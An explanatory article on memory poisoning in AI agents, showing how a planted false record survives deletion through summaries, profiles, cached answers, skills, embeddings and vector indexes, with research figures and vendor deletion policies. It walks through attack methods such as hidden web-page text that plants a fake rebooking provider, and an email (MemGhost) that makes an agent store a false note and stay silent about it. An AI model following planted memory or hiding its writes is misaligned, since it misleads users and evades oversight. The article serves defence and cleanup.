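# Why deleting poisoned records is not enough: how summaries, embeddings and other derived data keep influencing an AI agent, and how to rebuild them

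## What an agent stores and what it derives from it

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks for a user. It reads messages and web pages, calls tools such as a calendar or a booking service, and chooses its next step based on the results. The language model itself retains nothing between sessions, so developers give many agents a long-term memory, a store of data that the agent adds to as it works and consults in later sessions. Memory poisoning means planting false content or instructions in that store. Deleting the planted item may not remove its influence, because the agent also condenses its records into summaries, indexes them for search and uses them to build answers and procedures, and this derived data remains after the original is deleted.

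A record is an item the agent took in and stored, such as a message, web page, tool output or note. A derived artifact is anything in the store that the agent computed from other stored items.

### The memory pipeline

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a memory gets written: the user tells the agent to remember something, the agent summarizes a conversation, the agent records what it saw on a web page or in a tool's output, or another agent passes a memory on. A person decides what is stored only in the first case.

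In the simplest designs, the memory is a text file. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its standing instructions and what it has learned about the user in plain files and loads the core ones at the start of every session, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has memory files. The version Cisco researchers examined put the first 200 lines of those files directly into the system prompt, the foundational instructions that shape the model's later behavior.

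A file of that size fits into the model's input whole, but with thousands of records the agent has to pick out the few that bear on the task. Agents often do this with embeddings. The system splits long records into passages, and a separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a passage about cancelled flights has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a passage about seat preferences has (1, 0), and the user's new question about a cancellation has (0.6, 0.8). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows. All three arrows here have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the question and the passage on cancellations,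 that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and for the question and the passage on seats, it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The agent therefore retrieves the passage on cancellations and puts its text into the prompt.

A vector index is a data structure that stores embeddings and finds those nearest to a query, usually without comparing the query with each one. Some agents search by other means. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a hospital-records agent that ranks past requests by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another.

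To save space, the agent also has a language model condense batches of records into summaries that can stand in for the originals. It may then merge several summaries into a profile of the user. Lin and colleagues point out that a summariser acting within its permissions can turn a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact, and an entry that becomes part of a general lesson may be given priority in retrieval and seem more authoritative.

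A cached answer is a finished reply that the agent keeps, so that it can serve the same or a similar question again without running the model afresh. A skill is a procedure that the agent compiled from earlier work and loads when a similar task comes up. (The same word also covers ready-made packages of instructions and code that people publish for others to install.)

Retrieved text goes into the prompt, the model acts on it, and the agent writes the outcome back into memory, where it can be retrieved again. Lin and colleagues describe simulations in which agents repeated personal details from a stored profile, and the users' replies then reinforced the profile. In the same way, a sentence from a web page can turn up in a conversation, and the agent's next summary may record it as something the user and the agent had discussed. Idan Habler, a Cisco researcher interviewed in Help Net Security's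 *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, calls mixing untrusted with trusted data "trust laundering" and considers the result extremely hard to trace.

Tracing depends on provenance, which is information about where a stored item came from. For a record, this can be a web address, a time and a note of whether the user confirmed the content. For a derived artifact, it must include the items that went into it, back through every summary and merge to the original writes. A system that keeps this information can represent it as a provenance graph, with arrows from each source to the items derived from it, and follow the arrows forward from a bad record.

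### Memory poisoning

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places where an agent will read it, written to make the model follow it as an instruction. Its effect usually ends with the session. Memory poisoning often starts the same way but targets what the agent stores. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes the difference as "do this now" versus "remember this and act later".

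In Faizan's example, a travel assistant opens a web page about travel disruption. The page contains visible advice about heavy rain and a hidden passage that presents "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. The browsing tool converts the page to plain text before passing it to the model, and the conversion removes the distinction between visible and hidden text. The agent stores the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user reports a cancelled flight, and the agent retrieves the claim and recommends the attacker's company. Faizan supplies a short simulation in code, which he calls a concept, not a full attack. It uses fixed text patterns in place of a language model, so it shows the sequence of steps but not how often a real model would store the passage.

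Attack success rates have varied widely in experiments with real models. The Hacker News reports on MemGhost, a research tool that writes a single email meant to make an agent save a false note, keep quiet about it and follow it in a later session. Over 56 test cases, the attack achieved all three in 87.5% of runs against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 when the agent was working in the background, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's tools on Sonnet 4.6. Each run began with the email already in an inbox that the agent reads, so spam filters could not have stopped it.

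Sunil and colleagues measured much lower success rates when the memory already held legitimate records. They tested 50 variants of MINJA, an existing attack in which an ordinary user plants bad records just by asking questions, on the hospital-records agent. The attack was meant to make a query about one patient return another patient's data. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and about 53% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With six legitimate memories, two of them about the same patient, success fell to about 7% and zero respectively, in part because the search now returned legitimate records.

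That is only partly encouraging. The test used one pair of patients and two small models from 2024. MemGhost mainly targets files that load in every session, where a planted note does not need to be retrieved by a search, but in background mode it also stayed above 80% against a vector-based store. In the hospital test, the agent using the Llama model still accepted the planted text nearly every time, though it did not act on it. A record that has no effect today is still in the store, and a later summary can include it.

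The delay between planting a poisoned record and its effect also delays detection. Lin and colleagues observe that a check that examines one exchange at a time can cover the write or the eventual use, but never both. Among the 2,614 simulated attack sequences described in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, some looked like normal behaviour for much of the interaction and became recognisable only near the end. Users are also unlikely to notice an attack, because a personal agent's file edits do not appear in the chat, few people open the memory files, and an agent running on a schedule often sends no message.

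It is less certain how long the gap lasts in practice. In O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, describes a false fact resurfacing weeks later, and Faizan's scenario allows a month. Both are experts' descriptions rather than measurements from real incidents. Even a few days matter, because the agent keeps summarising, merging and caching in the meantime.

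### Use by attackers as of late 2026

Most of the evidence on memory poisoning still comes from researchers, some of whom have tested attacks on real products. Cisco researchers planted instructions in Claude Code's memory files, and Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt.

Outside the laboratory, memory poisoning is best documented in advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Companies usually did this through a "Summarize with AI" button that also asked the assistant to remember them as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. The figures include all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says that their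 effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot.

Poisoned text can also arrive through published skills. One OpenClaw skill, self-described as a "benign memetic virus", has an installer that writes reminders into files the agent loads on every run. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) warns that deleting the skill's folder may leave those lines behind, just as deleting a poisoned record can leave its derived data in place. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills, judged 49 to be likely malicious and cited one of them as an example of memory poisoning. VirusTotal examined a skill from the same publisher and thought its current content was probably an art project or a social experiment.

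Criminals already write text for agents to read. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an instruction file, found on a customer's computer, that was designed to make a coding agent install a malicious package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that phishing emails now carry hidden instructions for the assistants that summarise inboxes. The emails target the summary being written, while the planted file targets the agent's instructions and settings. Neither is a confirmed case of criminals poisoning stored memories, but they would deliver such an attack in much the same way.

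### A travel assistant with eight records

A small example, close to Faizan's, lets us follow one bad record through everything an agent builds from it. A travel assistant holds eight records, r1 to r8. The first four are ordinary: the user's home airport (r1), a preference for aisle seats (r2), a hotel confirmation for Lisbon (r3) and the employer's spending limit (r4). Record r5 is a web page on travel disruption that presents a fake company as the official provider for urgent rebooking. The last three are genuine: the airline's fee for changing a ticket (r6), the dates of the Lisbon trip (r7) and a message moving the return flight by a day (r8).

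Each record is short enough to need only one embedding, so r1 has e1, r2 has e2, and so on up to e8. The assistant has built five more things from this data.

| Derived artifact | Made from | Content | Affected by r5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings e1 to e8 | One record each | Numbers used for search | Only e5 |
| Summary s1 | r1 to r4 | Airport, seat, hotel, spending limit | No |
| Summary s2 | r5 to r8 | Fake provider, change fee, trip dates, new return flight | Yes |
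| Profile p | s1 and s2 | The user's habits and current plans, with the fake provider as emergency contact | Yes, through s2 |
| Cached answer c | p | Reply to "Whom do I contact if my flight is cancelled?" | Yes, through p |
| Skill k | s2 and c | Steps for handling a cancellation, including a call to the provider | Yes, through s2 and through c |

Now someone discovers that the provider is fake and deletes r5. This removes one of the 21 items in the store, but the five that depend on it remain: e5, s2, p, c and k. Together with r5 they form the affected set, which is the poisoned record and everything reachable from it by following the arrows of the provenance graph.

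When the user next asks about a cancelled flight, the assistant finds c in its cache and returns the fake provider's name without consulting any records. If c has expired, the model answers from p and gives the same name. Clearing p helps only briefly, because the assistant will make a new profile from s1 and s2, and s2 still contains the provider. Skill k is harder to clean up than the others because the false content reached it by two routes, and removing c cuts off only one. Even with both sources removed, k would still work, because it is a stored procedure that doesn't need them.

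Deleting all six items would remove the fake provider from the store, but it would also remove the only summary of the fee, the trip dates and the changed return flight. It would delete the entire profile too, including the part that came from s1, which was never in doubt. But r6, r7 and r8 are intact, so the assistant can summarise them again without r5.

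## How poisoned content survives in summaries and consolidated memories

The travel assistant's summary s2 survives the deletion of record r5, as a plain copy of r5 would. A plain copy is easy to find, but a summary is harder to deal with because the language model that writes it rewords the content, mixes it with true statements and usually leaves out the source.

### From a web page to the agent's own notes

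Suppose r5 contains the sentence "Passengers who need urgent rebooking must contact ABC Travel Support, the official provider." The assistant summarizes r5 through r8 together and writes in s2: "Lisbon trip dates confirmed, return flight now a day later, airline charges a change fee, ABC Travel handles urgent rebookings." The first three statements are true, but the fourth is not, and nothing in s2 shows that it came from an unknown website.

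When the assistant merges s1 and s2 into profile p (consolidation), the line becomes "In an emergency, the user contacts ABC Travel," which turns a claim about a company into a claim about the user's habits. Once the assistant has used that line to answer a question and saved the exchange, the store also holds a genuine record of the assistant recommending ABC Travel, which the next summary can use. That record also belongs to the affected set, even though the attacker never touched it.

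Someone cleaning up might search the store for the text of r5, but its full sentence, the phrase "official provider" and the page's web address appear in no other record. Searching for the company's full name also fails, because the summariser shortened it. A search for "ABC Travel" would work, but only because this lie contains a proper name. If the page had promised that the airline waives its change fee for passengers who call within the hour, the summary might read "phone quickly after a cancellation to avoid charges", which shares no distinctive word with the original.

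Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often the source disappears. They had language models write memories of a task in which an agent had encountered untrusted text, then gave the agent those memories for a second task. In one example, a web page contained an instruction to resume a certain workflow for future monitor setup, and the resulting memory described this as the user's own workflow. On cases adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The models that wrote the memories were small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their prompt asked for helpful memories without asking them to keep track of sources. *Compaction Laundering* (2026)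 reports that a coding agent's summaries of its own running session also lose track of sources.

Text filters did little once the summariser had processed the poisoned content. With memories from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a filter for prompt injections left the attack success rate at 93.3%, the same as with no filter. A content filter cut the rate to 20% on one set of synthetic cases, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions. On a second set with more indirect attacks, the rate stayed at 93.3%. These filters look for suspicious wording, which a summariser tends to remove.

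Xu and colleagues propose that a summary may preserve information but must never raise its authority. They rank sources from unknown through external content, trusted tools and user history up to what the user confirmed and what the system itself supplied. For each claim q in a memory, the rule is

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q,

unless the platform has recorded an event, such as a user's confirmation, that permits an upgrade. Applied to profile p, the line about ABC Travel would keep the rank of an external web page however the profile words it, and the aisle-seat preference would keep the rank of user history. The platform stores the rank in a separate field that the summariser cannot edit, and checks it before a tool call. In their tests, with correct labels, no unauthorised high-risk action got through. The false content stays in the store, though,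 and the check applies to tool calls. An assistant that merely names the fake provider in a reply makes none.

A summariser can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) planted ten casual remarks that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator, and ran them through Mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them for an agent. Both products turned all ten remarks into flat statements about Alice's access rights, while a store that kept the conversation word for word did this to none of them.

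Five models acting as access-control agents received the same false claim in different phrasings, and the wording strongly affected how many requests they granted. With "Alice's clearance is admin", every model granted 81% of the requests, and a forged reference to a "system of record" made no difference. Adding "a user states" lowered the rate substantially for only one of the five. With "probably", the rate fell to between zero and 40%. A source label that survives only as words inside the summary therefore offers weak protection, which is an argument for the separate field. Preserving the original hedges helps when there were any, but an attacker can write a lie without hedges, as in r5.

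Kwon found the same problem without an attacker. Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role. When the products processed a session containing the correction, both updated the memory, and the agent granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened in a session the product never processed, the old statement stayed in memory, and the agent granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The scenarios are few and hand-built, so the exact rates will not carry over to other agents. But deleting r5 resembles the second case because it gives the summariser no new text to reconcile with s2.

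### Five ways of deleting a planted string

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives after a user asks an agent to forget it. They studied privacy, so they planted secrets rather than false information, but both pass through the same summaries. They took multi-session chat histories from LongMemEval, a long-term memory benchmark, and inserted sentences in which the user reveals a "private session token" such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. About 5.6 billion such tokens are possible, so an agent that later reproduces a planted token almost certainly got it from its memory.

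The researchers stored the histories at three levels of summarisation. Level 0 keeps the user's raw messages, level 1 keeps key personal facts, and level 2 keeps one sentence per session. They then deleted the token in one of five ways and questioned the agent again. In some questions they asked for the token outright, in some they asked what the agent remembered about the user, and in others they posed as a developer instructing it to print the memory.

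Their measure is the Forgetting Residue Score, or FRS:

FRSₜ(S, mode) = E[AERₜ(M′, c)]

Here S is the level of summarisation, c is a planted string, and M′ is the memory after deletion. AERₜ, the extraction rate, is the fraction of planted strings that the agent reproduces exactly from tier t, which is either the raw text or the summaries. E is the average over the test histories. The reported figure is the higher of the two tiers' rates, so a memory with a rate of 0 for its raw text and 0.21 for its summaries scores 0.21.

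| Deletion mode | Raw text | Summaries | Residue with key-fact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.20–0.22 |
| Raw only | String removed, old embeddings kept | Unchanged | 0.20–0.22 |
| Raw plus new summaries | String removed, text embedded again | Rewritten from the cleaned sessions | 0 |
| Full purge | String removed, text embedded again | String removed, empty entries dropped | 0 |
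| Tombstone | Redaction marker in place of the string | Redaction marker in place of the string | 0 |

Deleting the raw text had no measurable effect when the agent worked from key facts. Without summaries, the same deletion was fully effective, reducing the residue on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, from 0.79 to zero. On that model, one-sentence summaries gave results similar to key facts, with a residue of 0.19 after only the raw text was deleted. Every deletion mode that also treated the summaries reduced the residue to zero at every level tested, on both Gemma and GPT-4o-mini.

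The deletion test used only 50 histories, and the confidence intervals are wide (0.14 to 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini with key facts). The results show that deleting the original does not clean the summary, but they do not establish how often a summary retains what an attacker planted.

The random strings probably understate the problem for poisoned memories, because summarisers tend to drop meaningless tokens. Before any deletion, moving from raw messages to key facts cut the average extraction rate from 0.73 to 0.29 on Gemma, and one-sentence summaries on GPT-4o-mini cut it to 0.02. Chen and colleagues also measured recall of ordinary facts in the histories. On Gemma, as the summaries got shorter, recall of facts that can be reworded barely changed (about 0.44 to 0.43), while recall of details that must be exact fell from 0.40 to 0.32. A plausible emergency contact for travellers is the kind of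 information a summariser is meant to keep. Kwon's two products kept all ten planted promotions, though in very short conversations. Nobody has yet tested the five deletion modes on plausible false facts, so the true rate for an attack like r5 is unknown, but it is probably higher than one in five.

Exact matching affects both the score and the cleanup. The test would count an agent that said "your token is the violet one" as clean. The three successful modes tied when the operator knew the string and could search for it. If the lie were paraphrased, the full purge and the tombstone would have nothing to match in the summary. Rewriting the summary from cleaned sessions doesn't require recognising the lie in the summary, as long as the operator knows which sessions it came from.

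### How much six memory systems leave in use

Chen and colleagues built their own memory pipeline, whereas Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six published memory systems on the benchmarks ToolBench (tasks with software tools) and MemoryArena (long sequences of tasks that depend on memory). They invalidated a stored item by deleting it, correcting it, or changing the interface of a tool it described, then examined everything derived from that item.

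Their first measure, leak, is the percentage of the affected set that the agent can still retrieve and use afterwards. In the travel assistant, deleting only r5 leaves five of the six affected items available to the agent, a leak of 83%. The second measure, stale use, is the percentage of later actions that rely on invalidated information. The following figures are for deletions.

| System | ToolBench: leak | ToolBench: stale use | MemoryArena: leak | MemoryArena: stale use |
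|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep/Graphiti | 69.8% | 92.4% | 73.9% | 93.2% |
| A-MEM | 72.1% | 92.7% | 75.4% | 93.6% |
| Mem0 | 74.6% | 93.8% | 78.6% | 94.8% |
| MemR³ | 85.2% | 98.6% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| TierMem | 88.4% | 99.2% | 89.2% | 99.3% |
| O-Mem | 88.7% | 99.4% | 89.6% | 99.5% |

The leak ranged from 69.8% to 94.3% across all three kinds of change. The highest values came from changed tool interfaces, which resemble poisoning less than deletions do. Corrections fell in between, at 76.5% to 90.1%.

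Zhao and colleagues ran each system under its own rules for updating and retrieval. None of the six has a function that withdraws everything derived from a deleted item, so the figures show what happens when an operator deletes the source and relies on the system's ordinary behaviour. An operator who also found and deleted the derived entries by hand would see less leakage. The comparison is a baseline for the researchers' proposed repair method, which takes the whole affected set out of use before repairing anything.

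An artifact also counts towards the leak if the agent made it from a poisoned record, even if it contains no false content. If the summariser had dropped ABC Travel from s2, s2 would still count because r5 was among its inputs. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on how much false content remains, whereas the residue score, which counts only exact copies, is closer to a lower limit. This difference explains much of the gap between 0.2 in one experiment and 0.7 or more in the other.

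The stale-use rates above 92% most likely refer only to actions that touched affected memory, not to everything the agents did. The paper's task score gives a task no credit if the memory it relies on disappears without a replacement. Withdrawing every affected artifact after a deletion lowered the average score by 1.96 points out of 100 on ToolBench and by 4.00 on MemoryArena. By that formula, only about 2% and 4% of the tasks relied on affected memory.

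Mem0 switched in 2026 to a design that only adds facts and keeps old ones alongside new ones, according to *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 description of Mem0, so their figures may apply to the earlier design. There is little reason to expect the add-only design to do better after a deletion, since it is built to keep what it has already extracted.

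### What the vendors' delete buttons cover

Consumer assistants can also keep what they derived from a source after the source is deleted. According to OpenAI's current memory FAQ, *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. To remove information, a user must delete both the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, and also check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), files in the Library and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds that files saved separately from a chat survive its deletion.

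If a false claim arrived in an email and the user deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT can read the email again through the connected app. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. Users can't easily check whether the claim is gone, because the memory summary omits some details and the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete.

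This separation was part of the original design. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that users must delete them individually.

In its current design, Anthropic's assistant Claude saves memories by topic during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries generated from it, although users can view, edit and delete each one. If an organisation sets a data retention period, this also deletes memory entries not updated within that period, under certain conditions. Another help page, *Delete or rename a conversation*, says that deleted conversations are removed from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days but does not mention memory entries, so a user who reads only that page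 could easily assume that the entries are deleted too.

In the older design, which a small number of business customers still use, Claude summarises conversations and combines the summaries into one overview, which it updates every 24 hours. Deleting a conversation also deletes its summary, and the overview drops the content at the next update. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the announcement of the new design to 25 August 2026. The new design gave users immediate updates and a memory they can inspect topic by topic, but deleting a conversation no longer removes what Claude derived from it. The older design shows that a large consumer product can remove deleted content from its summaries. Anthropic does not explain whether the daily update writes the overview from scratch or edits the existing one, and an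 edit could miss a reworded claim.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google does not specify in the three documents cited here whether a saved item outlives the chat it came from. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* includes chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the data the service generates, and gives users separate controls for deleting their activity and for managing information they asked Gemini to save. *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* states that deleting a chat also deletes the related activity and the documents and apps created in the chat, but it does not list saved information. Users edit and delete saved information on a separate settings page, according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

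Developers who build their own agents on a cloud service have more control but must do more of the work themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has one command for deleting a stored conversation event, described in *delete_event*, and another for deleting the memories extracted from such events, described in *Delete memory records*. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank* names memory poisoning as a risk and recommends screening prompts, simulating attacks and running risky actions in an isolated environment. These measures aim to prevent an attack or limit its damage, but they don't clean up memories that already contain false information. Memory Bank keeps earlier revisions of each memory, so a developer can see how an entry changed as new material came in.

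AWS later added a feature that could preserve the source label. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026), an application can attach a value to each event, and the service keeps that value unchanged through extraction and consolidation and never merges records whose values differ. A developer could use this to mark web content as external and keep it out of summaries of what the user said. The travel assistant would then have written the claim about ABC Travel into a memory separate from the user's own messages, and that memory could have been deleted without losing anything else.

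Three months later, AWS introduced an option that makes cleanup harder. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) describes a function that lets an application submit content for extraction without storing the original as an event. The service then holds only the derived memory. Unless the application keeps its own copy of what it submitted, investigators can't check a suspicious memory against the original or use the original to write a clean version.

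## How deleted text survives in embeddings and vector indexes

Deleting record r5 from the travel assistant's store can leave its embedding e5 in the vector index. The language model receives only the text attached to an embedding, so whether e5 can still mislead the agent depends on whether a search can return it and what text comes with it. Some indexes keep their own copy of the text. For example, the sample entry in Microsoft's instructions for Azure AI Search, a cloud search service, contains a passage, its embedding, and identifiers for the passage and its source document.

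| Failure | What happened to r5 | What a search does with e5 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live orphan | Someone deleted it at the source, but not in the index | Returns it with the old text | The agent keeps following the poisoned text |
| Stale vector | Someone edited the text without embedding it again | Returns the new text for the old questions | A useless result displaces a useful one |
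| Soft-deleted vector | The index marked the entry as deleted | Leaves it out of the results, though it stays in storage | Disclosure, or return from a backup |

### Live orphans

Live orphans arise because the documents and the index are often in different systems, with a separate job copying changes across. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on language models, a deleted document leaves the vector store only when the operator syncs the data source, according to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*. Syncs can now run on a schedule, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026) suggests daily syncs for fast-changing support pages and monthly ones for reference material. On the monthly schedule, a poisoned document could keep influencing the agent for weeks after its deletion. Even deleting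 the entire data source leaves the embeddings in place if the operator has chosen AWS's "Retain" policy.

Azure AI Search can miss a deletion. Its indexer, the job that copies changes into the index, removes an entry only if it runs while the source file is soft-deleted, meaning the storage service has marked the file as deleted but still holds it. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* therefore advises keeping soft-deleted files for much longer than the interval between runs. If the file is gone before the indexer runs, its entry stays in the index until the operator deletes it by hand. This is a risk after a poisoning attack, when the natural reaction is to destroy the bad file at once.

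Users have reported this problem. In *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, lakshmi (2024) describes deleting a document, resetting and rerunning the indexer, and still getting answers drawn from the document. Another post, *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, reports that one index dropped the passages of a removed file, but a second index built from it kept them. These are individual reports, and neither establishes the cause.

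Software frameworks leave much of this to the developer. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, has a function that fills a vector store and can remove old entries. By default it deletes nothing, according to LangChain's reference page *index*. An "incremental" mode replaces outdated entries only for sources in the current run, so entries from deleted sources remain. Flowise, a tool for assembling such applications, gives an example with two documents, Cat and Dog. After someone deletes Dog and changes Cat to Cats, an incremental run replaces Cat with Cats but leaves Dog in the vector store.

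Of the four settings that LangChain lists, only "full" removes entries whose source has vanished. It deletes everything that the current run did not load, so a run that loads only part of the collection would also delete good entries. The enterprise search company Glean makes the same distinction in *Indexing modes*, where full crawls pass on deletions but use more resources and are never safe to run partially, while incremental crawls use few resources and pass on no deletions. After an attack, an operator who normally uses incremental runs needs to do a full run or delete the poisoned entries by hand.

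Deleting by hand can leave copies too. LlamaIndex, another framework, removes all of a document's passages from an index with one command but by default keeps them in the underlying document store, in case other indexes share it (LlamaIndex's *Document Management*). Another index might therefore still use them. Removing a file from an OpenAI vector store leaves the file itself in place (OpenAI's *Delete vector store file*), so a later job could add it back.

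### Stale vectors

Suppose the operator replaces the text of r5 with "Content removed" but doesn't recompute its embedding, e5, which is (0.6, 0.8). The user's question about a cancelled flight has the same embedding, so the cosine is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. The record of the airline's change fee, r6, has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.96. An agent that retrieves only the best match no longer sees the false claim, but it still retrieves r5 and misses the fee.

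The harm depends on how much the edit changes the record's meaning. If the operator had instead changed r5 to a warning about ABC Travel Support, a search using the old embedding would still return it for roughly the right questions.

Chen and colleagues tested deleting only the raw records, which leaves stale vectors behind. When there were no summaries, they found zero residue, as one would expect if the model reads only the text. However, they measured residue by questioning the agent and left residue in the embeddings themselves to future work, so their result does not cover someone who obtains the index file.

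When an index instead stores its own copy of the text, editing the source leaves both the old text and the old vector in the index. Searches can still return the earlier version, even though it is no longer in the source.

A pipeline can detect edits by storing a hash of each document, a short fingerprint computed from its content, and reprocessing the document when the hash changes. LlamaIndex's *Ingestion Pipeline + Document Management* describes this method. LangChain also uses hashes, but its default hash function, SHA-1, is weak enough that an attacker could craft two different texts with the same hash. In principle, the attacker could publish a poisoned page, wait for the agent to index it, and then replace it with the harmless text. The pipeline would skip the page as unchanged, leaving the poisoned version in the index. LangChain's documentation recommends a stronger function for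 new applications.

When the vector update does run, the delay can be tiny. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average of 3.54 milliseconds between a metadata update and the matching vector update in a system with separate databases, and no delay when a single transaction changed both. An edit that never triggers re-embedding matters far more for cleanup after an attack than this delay does.

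### How a graph index links its vectors

Soft deletion is common because of the way many vector indexes work. One widely used type, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), treats each vector as a node and links it to a limited number of near neighbours. Its bottom layer contains every vector, and each higher layer contains a random subset of the layer below.

A search starts at a node in the top layer, which has few nodes and so allows long jumps. It computes the distance from the query to each linked neighbour, moves to the nearest one, and repeats this until no neighbour is closer. It then continues from the same node one layer down. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the nearest nodes found so far and returns the nearest few. A longer list makes the search slower but more accurate.

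This makes every node both a possible result and part of the route to other nodes. If every route to e6 runs through e5, removing e5 and its links makes e6 unreachable, and the assistant can no longer find the change fee even though r6 is intact. One solution is to link the removed node's neighbours to each other. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) notes that searches then work as they did before. But removing a node with 32 neighbours would require up to 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 links between them, and the index is fast only because each node has few links.

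Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, compared three ways of deleting vectors from an HNSW index: marking nodes as deleted, removing them along with their links, and rebuilding the graph from the remaining vectors. They kept 500,000 vectors in the index and repeatedly replaced 100,000 of them with new ones. Marking was by far the fastest method, but after five rounds it gave the worst searches and rebuilding gave the best. Accuracy settled at a stable level with removal but kept falling each round with marking, because the search drops marked nodes only after finding them and has fewer results left to return. Where accuracy requirements are strict, the researchers suggest marking until accuracy is about to fall below the target, then rebuilding.

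A vector marked as deleted also stays in use during the search. Culatana and Li (2026), in *Beyond Output Filtering*, tested FAISS, an open-source search library, on 114,516 vectors, of which they had deleted 70%. FAISS computed exactly as many distances with its built-in filter for deleted entries as without it. All 100 searches they examined in detail compared the query with at least one deleted vector, though none returned one. Culatana and Li treat this as a privacy compliance problem, because a user who sees only the results can't exploit it.

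### What *Ghost Vectors* recovered from storage

In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues examined what soft deletion leaves on disk. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts into each of three systems and deleted 500. They assumed an attacker who can read the stored files, such as an insider or someone with a stolen backup.

In ChromaDB, a vector database, ordinary requests for the deleted records returned nothing, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors from storage almost unchanged. They also recovered all 5,000 vectors from FAISS. This is less surprising because the FAISS index they used has no delete function, so an application has to hide unwanted entries itself.

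The evidence for Weaviate, the third system, is indirect. The researchers couldn't read the vectors in its file format, so they inferred that the vectors persisted because disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletion. Disk use would also grow in a database that writes deletion markers first and cleans up later. Disk use is also weak evidence of whether cleanup has finished. In a forum post, *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a user who deleted about 600,000 of 4 million vectors saw no change in disk use, although the log recorded cleanup as finished.

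Chakraborttii and colleagues used an existing inversion model, trained to guess a text from its embedding, to turn the vectors back into text. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Data | Records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia excerpts | 500 | 0.207 | Not broken down |
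| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 0.185 | 46.4% of places, 25.5% of people's names, 6.2% of organisations |
| Invented clinical records | 1,000 | 0.085 | 73.4% of genders, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| Simulated patient histories | 1,000 | 0.290 | All age and gender markers |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | Below 0.01 | Almost nothing |

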